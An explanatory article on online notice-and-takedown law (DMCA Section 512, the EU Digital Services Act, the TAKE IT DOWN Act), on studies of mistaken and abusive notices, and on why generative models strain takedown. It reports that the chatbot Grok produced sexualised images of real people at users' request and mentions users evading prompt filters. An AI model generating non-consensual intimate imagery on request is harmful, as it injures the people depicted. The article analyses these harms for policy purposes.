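# Reporting and fixing harm that comes from what an AI model can generate

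## How notice and takedown works, and what changes when a model can generate the harm

In notice and takedown, someone tells the operator of a website or platform that a particular picture, file or post is unlawful, and the operator removes it. *Notice and takedown*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, calls it the main practical remedy against defamation, infringement and unlawful publication online. Lawmakers designed it for material that people upload and companies store.

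A generative AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Some people use these models to make sexual images of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) or sexual images of children (child sexual abuse material, or CSAM). A platform can delete each image, but the model can still produce another for the next user who asks. The problem became widely known when Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, produced thousands of sexualised images at users' request from late December 2025.

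### The procedure, step by step

The best-known version of notice and takedown is in American copyright law. Congress passed Section 512 of the copyright statute in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under Section 512, hosts owe no damages for their users' infringements if they remove infringing material promptly once they learn of it and meet some other conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. This protection is known as safe harbour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the notice and takedown process in five steps.

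1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice. It names the work, identifies the infringing material and gives enough information for the host to find it, which often means a web address. The sender also declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The host removes the material, or disables access to it, "expeditiously".
3. The host tells the user who uploaded it.
4. The user may object with a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
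5. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court in the meantime.

A host can check a complaint before acting on it, but these steps don't require it to decide who is right. The statute, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 17*, protects a host that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A sender who knowingly lies is liable for the damage. Still, a cautious host has good reason to remove material before checking the complaint, so mistaken and abusive notices can get lawful material taken down.

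The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) follows the same pattern for all kinds of illegal content. A host is not liable for content it does not know about, and a well-founded notice gives it that knowledge. Notices concern "specific items of information", in the DSA's wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They should include the "exact electronic location", such as the URL, under the second paragraph of *Article 16*.

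### Four assumptions, and what a generator does to them

Notice and takedown works if the item already exists, someone can say where it is, someone other than the host made it, and either it stays gone once removed or the host can recognise it when it comes back.

Notice and takedown assumes that the harmful material already exists. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a long legal analysis of copyright along the AI supply chain, calls a valid notice "a roadmap". The notice identifies exactly what to take down, and the host can compare that material with the original. A notice to the operator of a generator concerns pictures that nobody has made yet, and each may resemble the protected work, or the person, in a different way. The complaint is also harder to check, because someone has to try to produce a certain kind of image to find out whether the system can, and for illegal imagery, trying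 may itself be a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explained in PBS News' *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the law has no exception or defence for research or testing.

Generated content can also be hard to locate. Many outputs go straight to the user who asked for them and never appear on a public page, which is one reason Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, consider takedown poorly suited to them. A person shown in a generated image may not know it exists. It is also not obvious where to send a complaint about the generator itself. One company may have trained the model, another may have adapted it into a product, and someone else may have typed the request. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single actor in that chain fully understands how the whole system works.

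Safe harbour depends on the material having an author separate from the host. Section 512 protects storage "at the direction of a user", and the DSA similarly covers information that users provide. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo point out in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that a generator's user provides only the prompt. The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who drafted the first model statute against distributing intimate images without consent, goes further in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, saying that a system that turns a prompt into a sexualised image is a co-creator. According to Lexgo's *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a host can lose its protection merely by using an algorithm, in its own interest, to decide how users' material appears. A company whose model makes the images seems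 to have an even weaker claim to protection.

The operator of a generator probably doesn't get the lighter liability that hosts receive in return for running a notice procedure, and probably doesn't have to run one either. Bassini and Palumbo propose extending the DSA's notice procedure and risk duties to generative AI, with the hosts' lighter liability as the inducement. The European Commission has gone part of the way by designating ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, but the designation covers only the parts that retrieve information, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

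The assumption that removed material stays gone was always the weakest of the four. The Copyright Office tells complainants that a work may be back online because they are seeing "a different instance" of it. Large hosts respond with hash matching, which computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known prohibited files. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, such as a crop, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. The lists also work better for some kinds of material than others. Ding and Suresh (2025) explain in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that databases of CSAM are comparatively easy to assemble because every sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal, whereas a nude picture of an adult does not show whether that adult consented.

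### Output, system and model

A complaint about AI-generated harm can target the output (a single picture), the model (the trained network that computes it) or the system (the product around the model, with its interface, filters and user accounts). News coverage tends to merge them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examines five headlines about Grok and has to separate a family of models, a chatbot that gives access to them, and X, the channel on which the chatbot posts its pictures. This matters in practice because one model can be available through several interfaces. After X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, journalists found that free users could still generate images through the website and the app.

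Operators can change a system quickly. They can block certain prompts, scan each output before delivery, or switch a feature off. According to Lawfare, Google switched off Gemini's image generation after the model drew Black and Asian Nazis. *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, a 2023 paper on copyright, predicted that "takedown" for a generator would look more like output filtering. Changing the model is slower and less certain. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of particular training data from a model's parameters and suppressing outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. According to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, retraining from scratch is the safest way to remove a work's influence, but doing it after every notice would be completely unworkable.

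People can intervene at many points, from the data to a single picture. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) lists many of the points inside the system, including rate limits and access controls. Ding and colleagues widen the list to eleven kinds of technology, including app stores, search engines and payment processors.

| Point of intervention | What someone can do there | What can still go wrong |
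|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove abusive images before training | The model may still learn to produce similar ones |
| Model | Train it to refuse, retrain it or withdraw it | Other people may hold copies |
| Filters | Block prompts and scan outputs | Users find wordings and images that pass |
| Account | Limit requests, restrict features, ban users | Banned users open new accounts or change service |
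| Distribution | Remove the tool from app stores and search results, or stop its spread on platforms | The tool and its pictures move to other channels |
| Single item | Delete it and add its fingerprint to a list | The next picture is a different file |

Not every measure applies to every generator. Keyword blocking, for instance, works only if the user types something. Ding and Suresh note that many "nudifying" apps take only a photograph as input, and that their operators built them for that one purpose and so don't want a filter. Outside pressure can work better in such cases. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider, which the site did not name, permanently withdrew its service.

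American law on intimate deepfakes has mostly targeted individuals and the distribution of images. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target technology companies or tools, and the great majority target individuals who create, request or share the images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to technology only where platforms distribute the images.

### A day's work, in invented numbers

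Suppose a generator makes and publicly posts 100,000 harmful images a day, and people report 2% of them. (All figures here are invented.) If a reviewer spends five minutes on each notice, the day's 2,000 notices take about 167 hours to review, which is 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if every notice is correct and the reviewers remove every reported image, 98,000 of that day's images stay up, and the generator makes another 100,000 the next day.

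Better reporting takes far more review work than filtering images before they are posted. For reporting alone to leave only 10,000 images up, people would have to report 90% of the images and reviewers would have to work 7,500 hours a day. A filter that blocks 90% of the images would leave the same number without any reports. If people then reported 2% of those 10,000, reviewers would need under 17 hours a day, and 9,800 images would stay up.

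These figures leave out the lawful requests that the filter wrongly refuses. If the same generator receives 10 million lawful requests a day and the filter refuses 1% of them, that is 100,000 wrongful refusals a day. Section 512's counter-notice would not help the people refused, because there is no removed picture to restore.

### Has the line between content and capability gone?

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues for regulating what a model can generate, before harmful content is made. It says platform law has relied on platforms providing capabilities, such as hosting and search, while users provide content. With Grok inside X, the company's own system made the pictures. The article argues that the ability to generate them was therefore their proximate cause, and that punishing the user or deleting the result treats a symptom.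 It compares this with product liability, where the law considers a design that predictably leads to injury as well as the person who last handled the product. Takedown scales with the volume of harmful content, not with the risk, as in the example above. Blocking prompts country by country does not help much either, since an image of someone in Britain can be made elsewhere and circulate in Britain within minutes.

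The argument about responsibility is strong, but "collapse" is too strong a word. A picture is still distinct from the ability to make it, and a court can still order the picture deleted without affecting that ability. The roles did merge in Grok's case, because one corporate group ran both the generator and the platform that published its output. The proposed remedy is also somewhat inconsistent. The article calls for regulators to govern capabilities "at the model level", but it asks X for a worldwide ban on certain prompts, which would change the system around the model and leave the model itself as capable as before.

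One reply is that users choose the prompts. *Did Grok break the law?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, points out that people who knowingly prompt a system for CSAM involving real children already face prosecution in the United States, and that people depicted in such images may be able to sue for invasion of privacy or defamation. Copyright scholars have sketched a similar regime that treats a generator as a tool like Photoshop and holds the user responsible for what it makes. This is right but incomplete, because pursuing users one at a time runs into the same problem of volume as pursuing pictures one at a time. FIRE also wants xAI to improve its safeguards, but it trusts public pressure and the threat of lawsuits to achieve this, and fears what governments would do with broad new powers over speech. It therefore disagrees with Just Security mostly about who may compel the fix.

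The objection that these models also have lawful uses is harder to answer. In American copyright law, the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision on video recorders shields the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses even if some buyers infringe. Most nude and sexual material depicting adults is also protected speech, as FIRE stresses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), have likened aligning AI models to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". A Just Security article answers that dual use is a poor defence when the harm is foreseeable and severe and proportionate controls could reduce it. This answer depends heavily on the last condition. Refusing to undress photographs of real people probably restricts lawful users very little. The condition is much harder to meet for code models that can write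 malware, which the article also mentions, because a security tester and an attacker may type the same request.

Nobody in this debate has shown that takedown is unnecessary. Disabling a generator removes none of the pictures already in circulation, and Just Security calls for addressing both the content and the capability. Ding and Suresh likewise call for response as well as prevention. They object that takedown alone leaves "an unimpeded stream" of new images and puts the work of removal on survivors, many of whom cannot face a long procedure or do not want to report. Even a complete repair of Grok would not end the supply, because people with some computer science knowledge can take an ordinary, harmless model and train it on pornography, as an interviewee explains in Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026). The repair would only make the images harder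 to produce.

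## Copyright takedown in the United States: what studies found about errors, abuse and automation

Under Section 512, a host removes material when a copyright owner complains and restores it if the user objects. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed hosts and notice senders, then worked with law students to check two random samples of real requests by hand. In the larger sample, where nearly all the requests were automated, about three in ten were of questionable validity. Users hardly ever objected to a removal, and the companies that received the most notices had stopped reading nearly all of them.

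### What each side has to declare

The sender of a notice identifies the work and the infringing material, signs the notice, gives contact details, and declares that the notice is accurate and that the sender is authorized to act for the copyright owner. Only the declaration of authority is made under penalty of perjury. A studio's agent who mistakes a film review for a pirated film therefore doesn't risk perjury, but the reviewer has to swear to a counter-notice under that penalty to contest the removal.

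American courts have kept the takedown procedure tied to specific items. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a host loses its protection through knowledge of infringement only if it knows of particular infringements and leaves them up. Knowing in general that users infringe is not enough. In *UMG v. Veoh*, another appeals court declined to require a host to block new uploads of a file it had already removed.

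Hosts must close repeat infringers' accounts only "in appropriate circumstances", and the statute does not define "repeat infringers" or "appropriate circumstances". Most hosts count strikes. When Urban and colleagues wrote, YouTube closed an account after three strikes, though a strike lapsed if the user completed an online "copyright school" and went six months without another strike. One host they interviewed suspended a user's posting rights at the second notice. Since a notice is only an accusation, a user can lose an account, as well as the posts, because of a few false notices that nobody contests.

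Section 512(f) makes anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice liable, including for legal fees, but courts have made it hard to use. In 2004 an appeals court held that a sender needs only a sincere belief in the claim and does not have to investigate it fully. *Lenz v. Universal* (2016) added a duty to consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news and teaching, but the test is still the sender's own belief. Senders occasionally lose. In 2004 a court found that the voting-machine maker Diebold had misrepresented its claim and had apparently used the statute to suppress embarrassing material.

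### Hosts that read their notices and hosts that can't

The first of the three studies consisted of surveys and confidential interviews with 29 online services and six large notice senders. Most of the services still processed notices by hand. Nine received fewer than 100 notices a year, and a typical team had one to three people, who often handled privacy and trademark complaints too. Services that work this way, which Urban and colleagues call "DMCA Classic", do refuse requests. In 2014, according to public reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused 76% of its 21 requests, and Reddit refused 62% of its 176.

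Only nine of the 29 services interviewed had automated their handling of notices or gone beyond what the statute requires, but they included some of the dominant services in their fields. One of the 29 had received fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 and was receiving over a million requests a month by the time of the interviews. At that volume, software matches each claim to a file or link, removes that file or link, and passes a small share of unusual cases to a person. Services often process notices from "trusted" senders faster. One service automatically and immediately removed whatever a trusted sender named, and told the user only afterward. Others let trusted senders delete files themselves, and one enforcement firm could do this at eighteen file-hosting services.

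Some services also tried to stop removed material from coming back. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that copyright owners supply. After a notice about one shared link, Dropbox used hash matching to stop other users from sharing the identical file. Large copyright owners wanted more of these systems because they found removing links one at a time hopeless against sites that rotate links automatically and communities that repost a file within minutes. Smaller services feared that law or custom would come to require such systems, which they could not afford.

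Reading notices doesn't guarantee good decisions. Four of the 29 services removed everything that anyone complained about. Several others said they usually removed material when in doubt, even if lawful material on the same page went with it. One large recipient found that 7 to 8% of requests concerned material that was not on its servers. Its staff would search up to six times before giving up, for fear of missing something. At another, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving wrongly targeted material up.

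Services and senders received few of the counter-notices that were supposed to catch mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and many received none. One sender counted seven in two years, compared with nearly 9,000 notices it had sent to Google. Two resulted from the sender's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites whose operators knew that nobody would sue them there.

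Users' silence is weak evidence that the removals were right. Services said that users rarely know copyright law and that the wording of notices frightens them. A user who objects also risks a lawsuit from a company with far more money, and must give that company a name and address. One service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had tried to learn where their former wives lived by filing complaints about pictures the women had posted. Search engines have no duty to tell a page's owner that they have removed a link to it, so the owner may never find out.

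The interviews also have gaps. Urban and colleagues did not interview anyone whose material was removed, or any of the pornography companies that respondents described as especially aggressive senders of takedown notices. Some services refused to be interviewed. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the accounts, although many were unflattering to the people who gave them.

### What "questionable" means

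For the second study, Urban and colleagues used Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. They took the notices from May to October 2013. One notice can list thousands of links, so they counted each demand to remove something as a separate request. The 288,675 notices contained 108,331,663 requests, 99.8% of them to Google's web search. Reviewers compared the work named in each of 1,826 randomly chosen requests with what they found at the link.

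In 4.2% of the sample, the link led to something other than the work named in the request. A request about the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and one on behalf of HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Another, sent for Microsoft, targeted the 397th page of results for a search that included the word "home". That page listed *Extreme Makeover: Home Edition* but no Microsoft products. Some senders had not checked that their targets still existed. The enforcement firm MarkMonitor/DtecNet sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed at least eight months before.

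A larger group of requests, 28.4%, had features that raised questions about their validity. Accounts differ on whether this group includes the outright mismatches. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* includes them, while the study's own summary describes the 28.4% as having "other characteristics". *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version, gives a single figure of 31%. The two groups add up to 32.6%, so 31% would fit if they overlap slightly.

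The table sets these results beside those of the third study, on Google Image Search. It leaves out one very active sender there.

| Problem with the request | Web sample | Image Search, without the largest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell which material is meant | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Copyrighted work not identified | 4.6% | Negligible |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% | 15.1%, including thinly protected product photos |
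| Doubtful ownership | Not given | 6.1% |
| Work probably out of copyright | Not given | 1.0% |
| Any of these or similar problems | 28.4% | 36.8% |

A request classed as questionable may still have been valid. The largest group in the web sample consists mostly of requests that linked to a page of search results, or a similar page of links, without identifying the entry at fault. Some of those entries may well have been pirated copies, since over two-thirds of all the requests targeted torrent or file-search sites. The fair-use group contains remixes, cover versions and ringtones that might have had a defence, but the reviewers lacked the information to decide.

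Other choices lowered the figure. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, usually because it was gone, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else was wrong with it. Google also excluded duplicates and some of the notices it had refused from the archive. The share of requests that covered lawful material is probably well below 30%, given where most of them were directed, but the sample isn't enough to determine how far below.

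The firmest figure is the 4.2% of requests that were mismatched, which would mean about 4.5 million in six months. Urban and colleagues put the range at 2 to 7 million because they applied the same margin of error to every result: 2.29 percentage points, which is the margin for a share near 50%. For a share of 4.2% in a sample of 1,826, the standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.042 × 0.958 ÷ 1,826), gives about 0.9 points, which narrows the range to roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million.

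### One person and half the complaints

Automated requests far outnumbered others in the web sample, so the third study looked only at Google Image Search, which had received about 33,000 requests in the same six months. Reviewers checked 1,732 of them and found 70.2% questionable. Individuals and small businesses had sent most of the requests reviewed, apparently by hand, and these more often targeted blogs, forums and social media than pirate sites.

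One person in Sweden, whom Urban and colleagues call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample. She was in a dispute about modelling photographs, and most of her requests targeted forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. None of her requests was really about copyright. Excluding them lowers the questionable share from 70.2% to 36.8%. Six other senders made more than half of the remaining requests, so even the lower figure depends heavily on a few senders.

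Many of the other mistakes were understandable. People with privacy complaints used a copyright form to ask Google to remove photographs of themselves, but the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. (Intimate images now have a separate 48-hour rule.) Other requests look more like business tactics, such as a shop trying to remove a competitor's product photographs.

Google removed 58.8% of the links and refused the rest, but only 29.8% of the requests were free of obvious problems. If both figures describe the same requests, at least 29% of the total were questionable requests that Google granted, even assuming it granted every sound one. That is about half of everything it removed.

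### How far the objection about Google reaches

Google and the Sloan Foundation helped fund this research. Google's contribution was a gift to The American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Karaganis worked. When the study appeared, TorrentFreak noted that its conclusions were very much in line with Google's position and that Google would no doubt use it in lobbying. Google also received 99.4% of the notices in the archive sample.

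The funding is a good reason to check the coding closely, since deciding whether a request is "questionable" requires judgment. Urban and colleagues report that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. They gave senders the benefit of the doubt and identified the notices behind their examples of mismatches so that readers could look them up. Some of their findings were also awkward for Google, including how many doubtful requests it granted and how its filtering systems could shut out smaller competitors. Bias is still possible in the borderline categories, but it would be much harder to bias the count of requests that named one work and targeted another.

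The sample is a more serious problem, because Google's web search is an extreme case. It receives far more requests than almost any other service, has a special programme for bulk senders, and removes links while the page stays online. The archive also had no YouTube notices. Urban and colleagues say their percentages do not describe notices in general, so 28.4% is not an estimate of the error rate for American copyright takedown as a whole. A small web host that gets 50 notices a year may see a quite different mix.

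But some of the findings, including the near-absence of counter-notices and the tendency to remove material when in doubt, come from the interviews rather than Google's data. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter, published in 2006, covered 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before most notices were sent in bulk. It found that 31% raised serious questions about the underlying copyright claim and that nearly 10% failed to meet the statute's formal requirements. The earlier study isn't fully independent of the later one, because it drew on the same archive and shares an author. Its categories also differ somewhat. Still, its results suggest that automation alone doesn't explain bad notices.

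### Bots made fewer mistakes, and nobody could check them

Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" and that the trouble with automation was that it raised the volume until meaningful review became difficult or impossible. The samples support his claim about averages. Of the mostly hand-written image requests, 36.8% were questionable, or 70.2% with Miller's included, compared with 28.4% of the automated ones. This does not show that software judges copyright better than people do. The automated requests mostly targeted pirate sites and were sent for record companies and film studios that know what they own, while the human senders were amateurs with all kinds of grievances. Several hosts had noticed the same pattern and gave extra scrutiny to first-time senders.

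The 28.4% represents about 30 million requests in six months, while 70.2% of the image requests is only about 23,000.

Daniel Seng's 2014 study of over half a million archived notices, as reported by Urban and colleagues, found that Google received 4,275 takedown notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012. The 2012 notices contained more than 54 million requests. By 2014 the company was handling 345 million requests a year, and by early 2016 between 17 and 21 million a week. At 19 million requests a week, spending ten seconds on each would take nearly 53,000 hours of work a week, or about 1,300 people working full time.

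Google granted 97.5% of requests to remove search results, according to Karaganis and Urban's *The rise of the robo notice* (2015), which found this rate relatively low for companies that receive automated notices in bulk. If the same rate applied to the 2013 sample, Google must have granted over 90% of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

Trusted status did not seem to mark out the accurate senders either. Google reserved its bulk programme for senders with a record of accurate notices, and members sent over 95% of the requests in the 2013 data. Yet Seng found that Google had granted 96.2% of trusted senders' requests on average, slightly less than its overall rate, and under 86% for three of them. A faster lane for regular complainants saves work for everybody, but someone still has to check how often they are wrong. (People who handle reports of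 software and AI flaws now have a similar problem with floods of machine-written submissions.)

### A false notice against a news story

The errors described so far mostly come from carelessness or confusion. Nearly every host interviewed also described deliberate abuse, in which people used notices to silence critics or harass competitors. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes a recent example. In March 2026 the British trade publication Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys respected news sites, replaces their journalists with AI-generated writers and fills the pages with gambling links. Within days the article had disappeared from Google's search results.

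Someone using the name "US Hub" had complained that Press Gazette had copied an article from the technology site The Verge word for word, including its images. The Verge's article was about a different subject, Google's measures against manipulation of its search rankings. A second complaint led to the removal of a follow-up by the trade site Search Engine Land. Nobody has established who sent either complaint.

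Google had restored the Press Gazette article to its search results by 31 March. The article had stayed on Press Gazette's own site, but readers searching Google for its exact headline could not find it during what was probably the period of greatest interest. A few days may be enough for someone who wants to bury a news story. Techdirt considers Google better than most companies at refusing bad notices, and a glance at the two articles would have exposed this one. The case can't show how common such notices are, but it shows that a bad notice with all the required statements could still succeed in 2026, against a professional newsroom and at a company with decades of practice.

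How easily dishonest people can abuse a duty to remove material on complaint depends on the penalty for false complaints and the legal risk to hosts that refuse them. Under section 512, the penalty is far too low and the legal risk far too high. A new law could set both differently, so Techdirt goes a little too far in concluding that any new duty of this kind would give dishonest people another weapon.

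### Why removing is the safe choice

A notice costs almost nothing to send, and software brings the cost of each additional one close to zero. A false notice costs the sender little more, because the victim has to prove that the sender knew it was false, and then usually recovers only provable losses. If the sender is anonymous, the victim has to find them first. Most hosts told Urban and colleagues that suing was not worth the expense.

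The host also risks more by leaving material up than by removing it. If it leaves infringing material up after a valid notice, it can lose its safe harbour and face statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 for each work, even if the owner proves no loss. If it removes lawful material, the user could in theory sue, but many hosts exclude such claims in their terms of service.

A calculation with invented figures shows how strongly this favours removal. Suppose losing a lawsuit over one work would cost a host $10,000, and wrongly removing a post would cost it $50 in annoyance and lost custom. If p is the chance that the notice would lead to a successful lawsuit, keeping the post costs p × $10,000 on average and removing it costs (1 − p) × $50. Removal costs less whenever p is above about 0.5%, so a host that cares only about money should remove the post even when it is 99% sure that the complaint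 would fail in court. Checking the complaint also costs money, which is a further reason to remove the post without checking.

If the host depends on a loyal community and a wrongful removal costs it $1,000 in goodwill, the break-even point rises to about 9%, and refusing a weak notice starts to make sense. This fits the interviews, in which the services most willing to refuse notices received a manageable number of them and had users who might leave. Many of their staff also believed they owed it to users to resist abuse.

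Urban and colleagues proposed changes for both notice senders and hosts. Senders would have to swear to a good-faith belief that the infringement claim itself is accurate, as users who object already do for their claims. The law would penalize reckless as well as knowing misrepresentation, and victims could claim fixed damages without proving a loss. Hosts could restore material as soon as they received a valid counter-notice, and courts would have more freedom to reduce damages against hosts. In the example, cutting the cost of a lost lawsuit from $10,000 to $1,000 would raise the break-even point from 0.5% to nearly 5%. More lawful posts would stay up, but so would some infringing ones, because a host that refuses more notices will sometimes refuse a valid one.

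## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: removing intimate images within 48 hours

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) and gave the people shown in them a way to have them removed. Websites and apps that host users' material must remove such an image, whether photographed or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. The procedure resembles copyright takedown, but it has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false requests.

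### The crime and the duty to remove

President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. For a synthetic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly published it online without the adult's consent, and that this caused harm or was meant to. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the adult had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The rules for real images are similar. If the image shows a child, the offence depends instead on whether the publisher intended to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

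The Act covers a synthetic image only if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", which excludes an obvious cartoon. Congress took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside the Act. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that many users asked Grok for revealing outfits rather than nudity, and the definition may exclude many of those images. The crime is publishing an image or threatening to, so a person who generates a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody does not commit it.

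Platforms had longer to prepare, because the statute requires them to have a removal process within one year of enactment, by 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began enforcing this part of the Act on that day. *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*, a guide by the law firm McCarter & English, gives the deadline as 16 May 2026, but the statute sets no calendar date.

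The person shown in an image can request its removal or authorise someone else to do so. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform judge this. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies".

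| | Copyright takedown (Section 512) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Sender's declaration | Good-faith belief, plus authority to act under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of good-faith belief |
| Copies | Only the material that the notice identifies | Known identical copies as well |
| Uploader's right to object | Counter-notice, with restoration after 10 to 14 business days | None |
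| Knowingly false request | Sender liable for damages | No penalty in the Act |
| Who can act against a platform that refuses | The copyright owner, in court | The FTC |

The duty to remove is broader than the crime. It applies to any intimate image published without the consent of the person it shows, with no exception for matters of public concern. A newspaper that posted a newsworthy nude photograph of a politician on a social network might commit no offence, but the network would still have to remove the photograph on request.

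### Does the duty reach a tool that only makes images?

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms", which are open to the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or "publish, curate, host, or make available" NCII in the regular course of business. The definition excludes email and broadband providers.

An ordinary image generator that returns each picture privately to the user is probably not a covered platform, because it isn't a forum and its operator can argue that supplying NCII is not its regular business. A "nudify" site, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, is harder to classify. Making these images is its business, and giving them to customers arguably makes NCII available. The FTC (2026) seems to lean toward treating such sites as covered. Its template for warning letters to them, dated 20 May 2026, states that FTC staff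 have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform. But the template also states that this is not a formal determination, and it doesn't explain which part of the definition applies. The argument for coverage would be stronger for any site with a public gallery of its customers' pictures.

Even if the removal duty covers all nudify sites, it does little to stop them from generating images. It requires a platform to remove an image published there after the person shown has identified it. A nudify site could comply by adding a request form and deleting whatever people report, while continuing to turn customers' photographs into nude images. If it sends each image to one customer and keeps no copy, the person shown has nothing to report. Minnesota and the EU have since passed bans aimed at the tools.

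The Act works better for a generator inside a social network. X is plainly a forum for user-generated content, and when a user asks Grok for a picture in a public thread, Grok's reply is a public post. The person shown can ask X to remove it. The removal duty depends on where an image appears, so it doesn't matter whether the user or the company's model made the picture, a question that causes much trouble for safe harbour. It is less clear whether the Act covers a picture that Grok returns privately in a separate app. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide for privacy professionals by Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, reads the Act's definition of a covered platform as applying to each service rather than to a whole company, and says it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service".

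### Warnings, complaints and prosecutions

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for people whose valid requests a platform has ignored or who cannot find a way to make one. The next day it sent letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. According to the FTC's announcement, they appeared to be breaking the law by having no removal process. The FTC asked them to reply within 48 hours and mentioned penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) notes that the agency did not publicly name the companies.

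The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the Act by autumn 2026. In September it was still encouraging people to use the complaint site, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The lack of cases matters more than it would in copyright, where any owner can sue, because the Act leaves enforcement of the removal duty to the FTC. McCarter & English point out that the FTC's own statute gives victims no express right to sue.

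Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), citing the legal newsletter Court Watch, counted three successful federal prosecutions involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images by July 2026. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch said it was unclear how well the Act could prevent more isolated abuse, because ex-boyfriends, classmates and strangers will keep misusing nudifying models as long as they can get them.

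Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025, and the forum MrDeepfakes closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other forums after these two events. It used trends in other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without them. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and the study found no sign of takedowns. One of the forums already held more than twice as many deepfake posts as an earlier study had counted on MrDeepfakes.

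The study can't separate the effects of the bill and the closure, and activity on one forum had begun to rise before either. Image generators were also improving during those months, which could have increased deepfakes without increasing other pornography. The data end in September 2025, so they cover the criminal law's first months but not the 48-hour duty. Still, they make it unlikely that the threat of prosecution alone sharply reduced the supply.

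### What happened to reports on X before the Act

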